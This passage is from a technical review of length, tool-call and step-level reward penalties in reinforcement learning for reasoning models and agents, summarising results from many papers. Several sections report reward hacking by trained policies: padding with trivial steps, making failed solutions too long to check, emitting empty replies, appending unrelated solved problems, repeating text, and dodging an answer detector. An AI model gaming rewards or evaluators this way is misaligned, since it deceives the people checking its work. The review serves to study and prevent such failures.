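One way to protect learning is to apply the length penalty only once the policy can solve the problem. Short-RL (Yuan et al., 2025), the method behind the stability evidence in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, does this for each response by penalizing only correct answers. A developer could do the same for a whole training run by adding the penalty only after accuracy levels off.

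Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, tested something close to this. They started with DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and rewarded shorter correct answers only on problems that the model usually solved. Some runs also limited responses to 4,096 tokens during training:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks |
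|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.3%, 3,043 tokens | 40.3%, 9,588 tokens | 62.8%, 6,057 tokens |
| 4,096-token limit only | 87.6%, 2,908 tokens | 40.1%, 8,821 tokens | 62.6%, 5,597 tokens |
| Limit and length reward | 83.6%, 1,837 tokens | 39.9%, 8,525 tokens | 60.8%, 4,839 tokens |

As intended, the length reward had little effect on the hard AIME problems, where responses shortened by only 11% and accuracy barely changed. On the easier MATH500 problems, responses shortened by 40% and accuracy fell by almost four points. The length reward probably caused this loss, since the token limit alone caused no such drop. A model that reliably solves a problem with 3,000 tokens may not do so with 1,800.

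The table also shows much less shortening from a 4,096-token limit than *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* found. Mu and colleagues started from a different model and used validation results to choose which checkpoint to report, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Waiting for accuracy to level off is partly consistent with the intermediate-length result. A policy trained without a penalty may already be past the length at which accuracy peaks, and some shortening would then help. But the developer still needs a rule for when to stop. Mu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on 200 validation problems had fallen by no more than one point. In the run with the 4,096-token limit, average accuracy on the four benchmarks still fell by two points.

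Small accuracy losses are hard to detect on small benchmarks. When Mu and colleagues ran DeepScaleR-1.5B 64 times on the 2024 AIME, its best and worst scores differed by more than 20 points. A loss of two or three points in a single run on that exam could easily be noise.

### What changes with model size?

A larger model can do without written reasoning on more of the easy problems and still depend on it heavily for harder ones. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B each once to answer directly and once to reason first. On the easy MultiArith problems, reasoning raised accuracy by 56 points for the Llama model but only 7 for the larger Qwen model, which could already solve most of them directly. On the harder GSM8K problems, reasoning added 32 points for the Llama model and 44 for the Qwen model. The two models come from different developers,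 so size isn't the only difference between them.

These experiments trained models with at most 8 billion parameters. The evidence from larger models comes from comparing finished responses. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in which the shortest responses to competition problems were two points more accurate than randomly chosen ones and used 31% fewer tokens. They also cite a finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost five times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 2025 AIME, with similar accuracy. Both findings suggest larger models also write more than they need. But choosing the shortest of several finished responses doesn't change the model, whereas a penalty changes how it reasons on every problem, including those where it needs the extra length.

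## What changes when the penalty is on tool calls, computation or complexity?

The penalties described so far charge for text that the model writes. That is a poor measure of cost for an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A one-line answer may follow twenty web searches, while a long essay written from memory needs none. Developers can instead give each resource its own price:

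trained reward = quality score − λ₁ × tokens − λ₂ × tool calls − λ₃ × seconds

Tools can also have different costs per call, as in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), where the agent has to finish within a fixed budget. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains a model to coordinate tools and other models, with a reward that balances correctness, efficiency and the user's preferences.

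A tool call usually costs more than its own price. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO* that the result stays in the context, so the model processes it again on every later turn. Suppose each search returns 1,000 tokens and the system caches nothing. The model then processes 1,000 tokens of results after the first search, 2,000 after the second and 10,000 after the tenth. The total over ten searches is 55,000 tokens, none of which would count toward a penalty on the tokens the model writes.

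Penalizing elapsed time differs from penalizing tool calls, because ten searches run at once take about as long as one. Few experiments have trained a model with a penalty on elapsed time. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) simulates a penalty on tool delays in a system that assigns each task to one of several agents. As the penalty rose, the share of tasks going to the largest agent, whose plans used the most tools, fell from 23% to 11%. But the penalty only changed which agent got the task, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent trained under a time penalty would behave.

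A developer with a budget in mind also has to decide where the penalty starts. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes rewards that change only at the limit, rewards that penalize use from the first action, and rewards that fall gradually once the agent has exceeded the limit. Other methods learn the size of the penalty during training. One raises the penalty as the policy exceeds a given budget more often, but caps it at 1, so a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) rewards correct answers for the share of the budget they leave unused, and gives this term more weight on questions that the policy usually gets right.

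A parsimony reward favours the simpler of two working solutions, such as one with fewer steps, a smaller code change or a less complicated program. It overlaps with a cost penalty when every step costs money, but the two can conflict because finding a very short program may take a lot of computation.

### When is a search worth its price?

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after a search. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the search raises the expected reward from 0.7 to 0.9, so it pays only when it costs less than 0.2. If a wrong answer costs −1, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without the search and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with it, and the threshold is 0.4. In general, with p for the chance of being right without the search, q for the chance with it, and w for the reward lost on a wrong answer, the search pays when

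price < (q − p) × (1 + w)

The price therefore sets how unsure the model must be before it checks a fact. If a search always brings accuracy to 90%, the model does better to search only when its chance of being right from memory is below these values:

| Price of a search | Wrong answer earns 0 | Wrong answer earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85% | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 70% |

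With a tool-call penalty of 0.4 and no penalty for errors, training favours answering from memory even when those answers are wrong almost half the time.

All of this assumes that the policy can tell which questions it is unsure about. Suppose it can't, and that without searching it gets half the questions right 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Its average accuracy is 70%, so with a penalty of 0.25 per search its best strategy is never to search, even though searching on the harder half would add 0.45 to the expected reward before the penalty.

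The calculation is an instance of an older idea, the value of computation, which Russell and Wefald formulated in 1991. A computation is worth the expected reward of the best action after it, minus the expected reward of the best action before it, minus the computation's cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied this to written reasoning. Their reward for a chain of thought was

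log P(right answer with the reasoning) − log P(right answer without it) − γ × tokens

where P is the model's own probability. For each question the model wrote four chains of thought, and training kept those with above-average reward and fine-tuned the model on them. The comparison was STaR, a similar method that keeps reasoning because it led to a correct answer. Averaged over science, common-sense, maths and logic questions, Llama-3.2-3B went from 47.4% with 223 tokens under STaR to 50.1% with 171. Llama-3.1-8B went from 61.9% with 215 tokens to 63.5% with 146. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlap for both models, so the gains are uncertain, but the saving in tokens is clear.

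Accuracy held up, which is a little surprising because the penalty was large. With γ = 0.1, reasoning that raises the right answer's probability from 20% to 80% gains log 4, or about 1.39, which offsets the penalty on only about 14 tokens. The selection step may have softened the penalty's effect, since it only compares chains written for the same question.

### Fewer calls at about the same accuracy

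Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, put the price on tool calls. They had tried adding a bonus for using few tools to the correctness reward, and found that the policy could earn more by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. So they multiply instead. In the PPO version,

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) × cos(πm/(2m + c))

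where m is the number of calls and c is a constant, which they set to the maximum number of calls. With c at 4, a correct answer earns 1 after no calls, 0.87 after one, 0.71 after two and 0.5 after four. In the example above, one search would give an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.87 = 0.78, so it would still beat answering from memory at 70%.

The GRPO version compares the number of calls in each correct response with the fewest that any correct response to the same question has used so far. If that minimum is one, a correct response earns 1 if it makes one call and 0.87 if it makes two.

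The baseline was Search-R1, which trains a model to use a search engine with a reward for correctness alone. Wang and colleagues tested both on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents:

| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions, correctness only | With the call penalty | HotpotQA, correctness only | With the call penalty |
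|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 40.3%, 1.74 calls | 35.5%, 1.01 calls | 27.9%, 1.72 calls | 26.0%, 1.03 calls |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 40.4%, 1.43 calls | 44.4%, 1.01 calls | 31.2%, 1.80 calls | 36.5%, 1.39 calls |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 44.9%, 3.28 calls | 44.6%, 1.04 calls | 38.0%, 3.74 calls | 38.3%, 1.46 calls |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 39.9%, 1.70 calls | 44.4%, 0.99 calls | 34.1%, 2.11 calls | 36.6%, 1.01 calls |

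The 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO made less than half as many calls on both sets, with almost no change in accuracy. It also beat its baseline on all five further question sets. The 3-billion-parameter PPO model, however, lost almost five points on Natural Questions and did not beat its baseline on any of the five further sets.

The penalty may not account for the whole effect, because Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to use tools only when necessary. They also report that GRPO training tends to collapse early and that their method delays the collapse, so the higher accuracy in the GRPO rows may partly reflect more stable training.

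With a code interpreter instead of a search engine, a 7-billion-parameter maths model kept its score of 36.7% on AIME 2024 while its calls fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 26.7% to 23.3%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 23.3% to 20.0% on both exams. Each of these losses is one problem out of 30. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a penalty that depends on difficulty, cites a 14.2% drop for Wang and colleagues' method. For its own method, it reports a 6.6-point gain on AIME 2024 with 44.4% fewer calls. The 14.2% matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0%, so one method lost one problem and the other gained two. The two results also came from different limits on the number of calls.

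Wang and colleagues conclude that minimizing tool calls maximizes a model's own reasoning. But if accuracy stays the same with fewer calls, the model could equally have dropped searches that never helped.

### A budget fixed before training

Many searches do seem to be removable. Ye and colleagues had an AI judge review 221 attempts by Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need web search, files and code. The judge found at least one removable tool call in 83% of the attempts, and classed 68% of all calls as removable.

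Their objection to Wang and colleagues' GRPO reward is that its standard of comparison moves with the policy. One lucky guess without a search lowers the minimum to zero, and from then on every response that searches loses reward. In CARE-PO, each training task instead has a reference budget that stays fixed. An AI judge sets it before training by reducing a known successful solution to its essential steps. A correct answer earns

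1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))

where u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the necessary evidence that the agent never found. Repeated calls count twice. With a budget of four, γ = 1 and all the evidence found, a correct answer earns 1.23 after two calls, 1 after four and 0.62 after eight. A wrong answer gets some credit for the evidence it gathered, but always less than a correct one.

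A low or high effort tag in the prompt changes γ, so that near the budget an extra call costs 2.25 times as much under the low tag. One set of weights learns both. Ye and colleagues tested it on 165 GAIA questions, three times each, with their own implementation of Wang and colleagues' method for comparison:

| Model | Untrained | Wang and colleagues' reward | CARE-PO, low tag | CARE-PO, high tag |
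|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

Both rewards reduced tool calls without a clear loss of accuracy. The agents were compared with untrained models, so the results don't establish that penalizing calls made them more accurate. A run that rewarded only correctness would show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the training itself.

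Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model used all 20 of its allowed calls on 15.6% of attempts, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer. With the low tag, the share fell to 1.4%, which accounts for 58.5% of the reduction in calls. The model had also made unnecessary calls in successful attempts. On the 37 questions it got right in every run both before and after training, calls fell by 57.5%, although the judge classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

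The necessary calls mattered more on simpler questions that need about two facts. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse than before training on all four benchmarks of this kind. On one of them, 2WikiMultihopQA, its score fell from 75.8% to 70.4% with the high tag and 63.2% with the low one. With the low tag, it made only 23% as many calls across these benchmarks as the untrained model. The 27-billion-parameter model made 35% as many calls and showed no significant loss.

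### When the agent stops calling tools

Penalizing tool calls can lead an agent to stop making them. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with Wang and colleagues' reward, calls fell to 0.01 per response after step 300, and the team had to evaluate an earlier checkpoint. The smaller models didn't collapse this way.

GRPO makes it hard for a policy to recover once it stops searching, because when every sampled response answers without a search, the group contains no example of a search helping. CARE-PO adds a known successful solution, including its tool calls, to each group. If most of the policy's own attempts fail, this solution scores above the group average and training moves the policy back towards it. Tool calls stayed well above zero at all three sizes. Since CARE-PO also penalizes missing evidence, and the collapse occurred in a single run, it isn't clear which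 change prevented it.

A strict limit on tool calls would not be a safe substitute. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a small fixed limit can cut off valid work on problems that need many steps. It also warns that aggressive efficiency penalties can destabilize training and lower final performance.

### Smaller code changes

When a coding agent fixes a bug, it outputs a patch, a set of added and deleted lines. *TRIM* (2026) defines the ideal patch as the shortest one that can be derived from the agent's own and still satisfies the task. Agents' patches are far from minimal. *Refine After Generation* (2026) compared patches from 28 approaches on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, with patches written by human developers. All 28 approaches changed more lines than the developers did, and the median approach changed 122% more. Their patches also added more branches, which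 makes the code harder to review.

Asking for a small patch may not help much. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for minimal changes produced patches that exceeded the human ones by 209%, compared with 191% for systems without that instruction. These are different systems, so the figures don't show how the instruction would affect any one of them.

A developer can put the preference into the reward instead. *BoostAPR* (2026) trains its reward models to predict a score of the form

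test and application score − γ × min(η × size of the edit, maximum penalty)

where the application score records whether the patch can be applied to the code at all. Suppose the full penalty is 0.2 and each changed line costs 0.01. A 10-line fix then loses 0.1, while fixes of 20 and 200 lines both lose 0.2. The cap protects a large fix that the bug really requires, but it also removes any reason to shorten a patch from 200 lines to 50.

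There is less evidence on how such a penalty affects finished code than on how it affects tool calls. Line count is also an imperfect target, since *Refine After Generation* found that a patch's size and its structural complexity can move in opposite directions. Tests rarely cover everything, so a shorter patch that passes may have lost a check that the program needs.

### How deployed models offer effort levels

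Many deployed models let the user choose how much reasoning to pay for. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, went through the technical reports of several open-weight models and found two main ways to train this. During reinforcement learning, developers can put the effort level in the prompt and vary the length penalty with it. Or they can fine-tune the model on examples in which each effort label comes with a response of suitable length. The published recipes often combine these:

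| Model | Settings | Published training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Non-think, High, Max | Reinforcement learning with a separate length penalty and context window for each mode |
| Kimi K3 | Low, high, max | Reinforcement learning with a separate token budget for each level |
| Inkling | A number from 0 to 1 | Reinforcement learning with a cost per token that depends on the number |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Off, medium, regular | Medium-effort examples from gpt-oss-120b, then length-adjusted rewards on about 2.5% of prompts |
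| Qwen3 | Thinking on or off | Examples with and without reasoning, then general reinforcement learning |

Under Kimi K3's unusually strict rule for checkable tasks, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and any response over the budget scores −1. A correct answer that goes over budget therefore scores below a wrong one that stays within it. Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, then distilled them into a single model by training it to reproduce their behaviour. For the earlier Kimi K2.5, Moonshot alternated between training with and without a budget, because a fixed budget can leave a model unable to benefit from longer reasoning. This alternation cut a related model's token use by 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark scores.

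DeepSeek also distils specialists into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, gives scores for the larger model, V4-Pro, in each mode:

| Benchmark | Non-think | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
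| MCPAtlas (tool use) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

The value of extra effort depends on the task. Max mode scores almost 12 points higher than High on the factual questions but no higher on MCPAtlas. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty, because Max also has a longer context window and an extra instruction to reason thoroughly.

An instruction alone does much less than training. When Ye and colleagues gave their low-effort tag to the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, it made 7.0 calls per question and solved 37.0%. With the same tag, the trained model made 3.4 calls and solved 39.8%. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also trained switchable modes in *SABER*. They report that their fast mode shortened reasoning by 65.4% on the MATH benchmark while accuracy rose by 3.6% over the base model.

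Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, the documentation for Inkling, says that a higher effort setting won't always produce a longer or more accurate response. Inkling's default is 0.9, which the documentation labels high, while Kimi K3 runs at max unless the user lowers it.

A list of effort levels also doesn't show how a developer trained the model to follow them. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the prompt template for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which gives effort as a number from 1 to 100 but doesn't specify the reward used in training. OpenAI hasn't published the training details for the effort settings of gpt-oss or GPT-5.6. Raschka suspects a mixture of fine-tuning and length penalties, which would fit the open recipes. But Qwen3's switch shows that a developer can offer a choice of effort without making the length penalty depend on it.

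## How does feedback on each reasoning step interact with length?

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so the number of steps can affect the total reward. Depending on how developers combine the scores, policies have learned to split their work into many tiny steps, write everything as one step, or skip the problem. A length penalty can correct some of these incentives, but a penalty that is too large creates others.

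### Where step feedback came from

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, compared step feedback with final-answer feedback on grade-school maths problems. Final-answer feedback produced about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels. But reducing the faulty reasoning behind correct answers required either step feedback or a reward model that imitated it.

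*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder competition problems and found that step feedback helped with final answers too. When reward models had to pick one solution out of many, the model trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often than the one trained on final answers. A step label can mark a mistake in the reasoning even when the solution reaches the right answer by luck and would be labeled a success based on its final answer.

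The PRM800K dataset contains about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, but it covers only about 12,000 problems, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM*. The cost of human labelling has led many later researchers to generate step labels automatically.

Using step scores to pick among finished solutions is safer than training on them, because a policy trained on the scores can learn to write in ways that raise them.

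### Why adding up step scores makes length pay

Reinforcement learning usually values an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it. Suppose one solution has three steps that each score 0.9, and another has six steps that each score 0.8. The totals are 2.7 and 4.8, so the longer solution is valued more highly even though each of its steps scores lower.

A developer could subtract a fixed charge for every step:

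| Charge per step | Three steps at 0.9 | Six steps at 0.8 | One step at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | 4.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.90 | −0.05 |

A per-step penalty of 0.7 gives the two solutions equal reward, but the policy still gains 0.2 for every extra step that scores 0.9. With a penalty above 0.9, every step lowers the total reward, so the shortest possible answer scores highest whether or not it is correct. The penalty helps only if useful steps score above it and useless steps score below it, and the two sets of scores may overlap.

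Averaging the step scores removes the reward for simply having more steps, but it lets high scores on easy steps offset a low score on a bad one. A solution with step scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 averages 0.7. Adding three trivial steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.8 without fixing the mistake.

Another option is to score a solution by its weakest step. The three-step solution above then gets 0.9 and the six-step one 0.8, and padding can't raise the score, because an added step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. But this rule slightly favors short solutions, because each step gives the reward model another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, independently of one another, a flawless solution has a 44% chance of at least one wrong rejection if it has 19 steps and a 70% chance if it has 39.

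### Training on the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, note that researchers often use the weakest-step rule to choose among finished solutions but train on sums. Their method, PURE, uses the weakest step in training as well. It keeps the usual summation but first reweights the scores:

new score of step i = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Here rᵢ is the original score, the sum runs over all the steps, and T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. With the paper's setting of T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.199, which sum to 0.202, close to the minimum. The weakest step and those before it are each credited with about its score, while the steps after it get almost nothing.

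In one training example, the policy wrote three planning steps and then six working steps that contained mistakes. Under summation, the planning steps had advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six working steps had negative advantages, so training would encourage the plan and discourage the attempt to carry it out. After reweighting, all nine advantages were negative, and the largest reduction, −0.32, was on the first mistaken step.

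Policies trained on the sum of step rewards learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one policy listed seven steps, such as combining the constant terms, but calculated nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the high scores that planning steps receive, which summation amplifies.

The experiments used three Qwen2.5 models, trained on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed scores, the 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% to about 30%. With the weakest-step rule, its average reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for verifiable rewards alone. It also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the verifiable-reward run's accuracy on MATH500.

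Adding verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of this run's five-point lead over verifiable rewards alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% compared with 60%. The combination also led on the other two models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect what happened when training continued.

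### Splitting a solution into more steps

Rahman and colleagues used a different kind of process reward model, which writes an explanation before judging each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its judgements with GRPO. One of their rewards combined the verdict with the share of steps marked correct:

reward = 0.6 × (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if not) + 0.4 × correct steps / all steps

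The step reward depends on the share of steps that are correct, so adding trivial correct steps raises it. A failed solution with three correct steps and two wrong ones earns 0.24. If the policy adds ten trivial correct steps, the solution earns 0.35. When every solution in a group fails, their rewards differ only by this share, and GRPO's normalization amplifies even small differences.

The average number of reasoning steps rose throughout training, along with the reward. At training step 80, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 reasoning steps. At training step 270, it used 39, including one just to say that the second number was also written in base b. Both solutions reached the right answer, but only the longer one mistakenly listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16, before ruling it out two steps later. Marking that step as wrong would have lowered the reward by only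 about 0.01. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tested with this reward model.

The number of steps grew even faster under a method called Selective Advantage, which has no explicit reward for the share of correct steps. It starts from GRPO's advantage for the whole solution, then sets the advantage to zero for correct steps in failed solutions and for wrong steps in successful ones, to avoid punishing good work or rewarding mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that the reward model performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. Under the method's formula, a failed solution gets no negative update if all its steps are marked correct, so a policy can avoid negative updates by making its failed solutions too long to check properly.

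Rahman and colleagues describe this growth in runs without step penalties. When the method was properly constrained, Selective Advantage gave their best result, averaging 44.0% on MATH500 and two years of AIME, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for verifiable rewards. But *ScalePRM* gives neither a formula nor a size for its step penalties, so we can't tell from this result how large a penalty works or how close it is to one that makes solutions too short.

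### Merging a solution into one step

Policies can also put a whole solution into a single step. This happened in both studies because of how the training compared responses, even though neither reward included an explicit penalty for each step.

In an early version of PURE, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other responses from every step. If that average is 0.05, the subtraction acts as a penalty of 0.05 per step, so a response with a total score of 0.4 ends up with 0.3 if it has two steps and 0 if it has eight. The reward model split responses into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines.

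As a result, the policy wrote responses as a single step with a very large number of tokens. In one example, it worked through a geometry problem at length and gave √545 when the correct distance was 30. Because the whole response counted as one step, the reward model couldn't locate the error. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by calculating the baseline over tokens and dividing by a constant, the maximum response length, much as Dr. GRPO does.

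Rahman and colleagues saw the same collapse with a reward they took from earlier work. Each correct step earns 1/K and each wrong one −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution, so a fully correct solution earns 1 however many steps it has. The method then subtracts the group's average reward per step from the reward for each step. If that average is 0.1, a correct one-step solution keeps 0.9, while a correct ten-step solution keeps nothing. This resembles reward bias substitution, since removing the advantage of having many steps created an advantage for having only one.

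These cases also show that step count and length are different quantities. A policy that decides where its steps end can get around a per-step penalty by writing longer steps, and a token penalty doesn't stop it from splitting the same text into more steps.

### Answers that leave nothing to mark wrong

The weakest-step rule lowers the reward for mistakes but doesn't require the policy to attempt the problem. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on step scores, the policy eventually produced replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The reward model gave these outputs high scores. It processes a response from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether a solution follows.

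In the main run, this began at training step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure in every run that used only step scores, and they call it inevitable with this type of reward model. Using verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented it, because an empty reply can't match a known answer.

Rahman and colleagues' policy did the opposite and wrote too much. When they trained it on the verdict without format rules, it attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could already solve. For instance, when asked how many minutes a walk took, it answered 2.5 when the correct answer was 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The reward model gave the response full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum for both versions of the process reward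 model, and accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

Rahman and colleagues then gave zero reward to any response that didn't contain exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Training became stable, and the policy averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for verifiable rewards. These rules block the appended problem whatever its length. A token penalty large enough to do the same would have to outweigh the difference between a failed verdict and a successful one, so it would also discourage long correct solutions.

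Even training that combines step scores with checked answers can fail late. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. Wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but training remained stable for 360 steps. At step 361, some very repetitive responses passed the answer check for the first time. Over five updates, the policy learned that repetition was rewarded, and by step 365 accuracy had collapsed.

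Cheng and colleagues gave repetitive correct responses a reward of zero, but this helped little because the policy began repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their detector missed. The process reward model also missed the repetition because its training data contained no such text. A length penalty on correct answers might have helped, since it would have ranked the repetitive responses below concise ones without detecting repetition, but PURE didn't include one.

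### Subtracting length from the step scores

The weakest-step rule also doesn't discourage padding within a step. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened the steps of existing solutions by duplicating them or asking DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite them more wordily. In a manual check of 300 lengthened sentences, 95.3% kept their meaning. Process reward models gave the longer versions higher scores, and ordinary reward models have shown the same length bias.

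CoLD combines a length penalty with a learned estimate of the bias:

corrected score = r × s − c × s − α × ℓ

Here r is the step's original score, ℓ is its length in tokens, and α and c are constants. A small second model produces s, a number between 0 and 1 that should reflect wordiness but not correctness. Zheng and colleagues add a little random noise to the step's token embeddings to keep the quality of the reasoning from affecting s.

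The first two terms equal (r − c) × s, so a larger s raises the corrected score of any step whose score is above c. Training rewards s for correlating strongly with length, whether positively or negatively, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the learned part lowers the scores of long steps. Only the α × ℓ term is certain to do that, and experiments are needed to show whether the learned part helps.

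In the main experiment, the reward model picked one of 16 solutions, most of them to competition problems from MATH500 or to GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. It scored each solution by its weakest step. These are the results for solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

| Scoring | MATH500 accuracy | Average length | GSM-Plus accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
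| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Learned estimate only | 44.8% | 525 | 71.5% | 304 |
| Both | 48.0% | 370 | 72.1% | 259 |
| Both, with the reward model retrained | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

The combination did better than either part alone. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a plain penalty can reduce accuracy, but their evidence is doubtful. A second table in *CoLD* gives 43.2% accuracy for the penalty alone on MATH500, but the average printed in the same row matches 44.8%. On these figures, the plain penalty shortened the chosen solutions by about a tenth without reducing accuracy.

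The setup exaggerates how much CoLD can reduce length. Eight of the 16 candidates were lengthened copies of the other eight, so a scorer could lower the average length simply by preferring each original to its copy. Accuracy also improved less for solutions from two weaker models, where the full method added at most one point on MATH500.

Post-hoc calibration raised the scores of ordinary reward models on RewardBench. But when Zheng and colleagues applied its locally weighted version to step scores, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 44.8% to 39.0%. A correction that works for whole answers may not work for steps, perhaps because a very short step often contains little reasoning to credit.

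Zheng and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using an existing process reward model with and without CoLD. They report that the model trained with CoLD was more accurate on MATH500 and gave shorter responses. This test is more relevant, but it compares CoLD only with the uncorrected reward model, so it doesn't show whether a plain length penalty would have done as well.

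### Penalizing only the text after the answer

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, find the sentence where the model first states its final answer and target all the reasoning after it, which they treat as redundant. Across four reasoning models and six sets of maths problems, this later reasoning made up almost 45% of the total. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share was about as large in wrong responses (42.5%) as in correct ones (39.8%).

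On MATH500, the same model's first complete answer was also its final one in 95.8% of responses. Stopping at the first answer would therefore change at most about 4% of the results, though some of those changes would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The reward is

reward = 1 − β × T if correct, 0 if wrong

where T is now the number of tokens in the tail. Chang and colleagues set β to 0.0002 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.0005 for one with 7 billion parameters. With the lower value, a correct response that reaches its answer after 1,800 tokens and then checks it for 1,200 earns 0.76. A response that needs all 3,000 tokens to reach the answer earns 1. With the higher value, a correct response with a tail of more than 2,000 tokens would earn less than a wrong one.

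Despite its name, Anchor-based Process Reward calculates one reward for the whole response rather than one for each step, so the derivation and the tail still share the same advantage.

The penalty also depends on finding the right sentence. The published models use a rule that looks for a matching answer near words such as "therefore" or "wait", and counts the tail as zero if it finds no match. So a policy could avoid the penalty by doing its checking before it states the answer, or by stating the answer in a form the rule misses.

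### Do targeted penalties keep more accuracy than uniform ones?

The results for APR do not show that they do. Chang and colleagues tested their models and several published ones on five sets of maths problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The figures below are averages over the five sets:

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | Tokens | 7B accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DeepSeek model) | 44.7% | 5,195 | 55.2% | 4,931 |
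| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 47.6% | 4,060 | 59.2% | 4,041 |
| *L1*, maximum length | 51.4% | 2,436 | 60.8% | 2,773 |
| APR | 52.0% | 2,449 | 61.6% | 2,137 |
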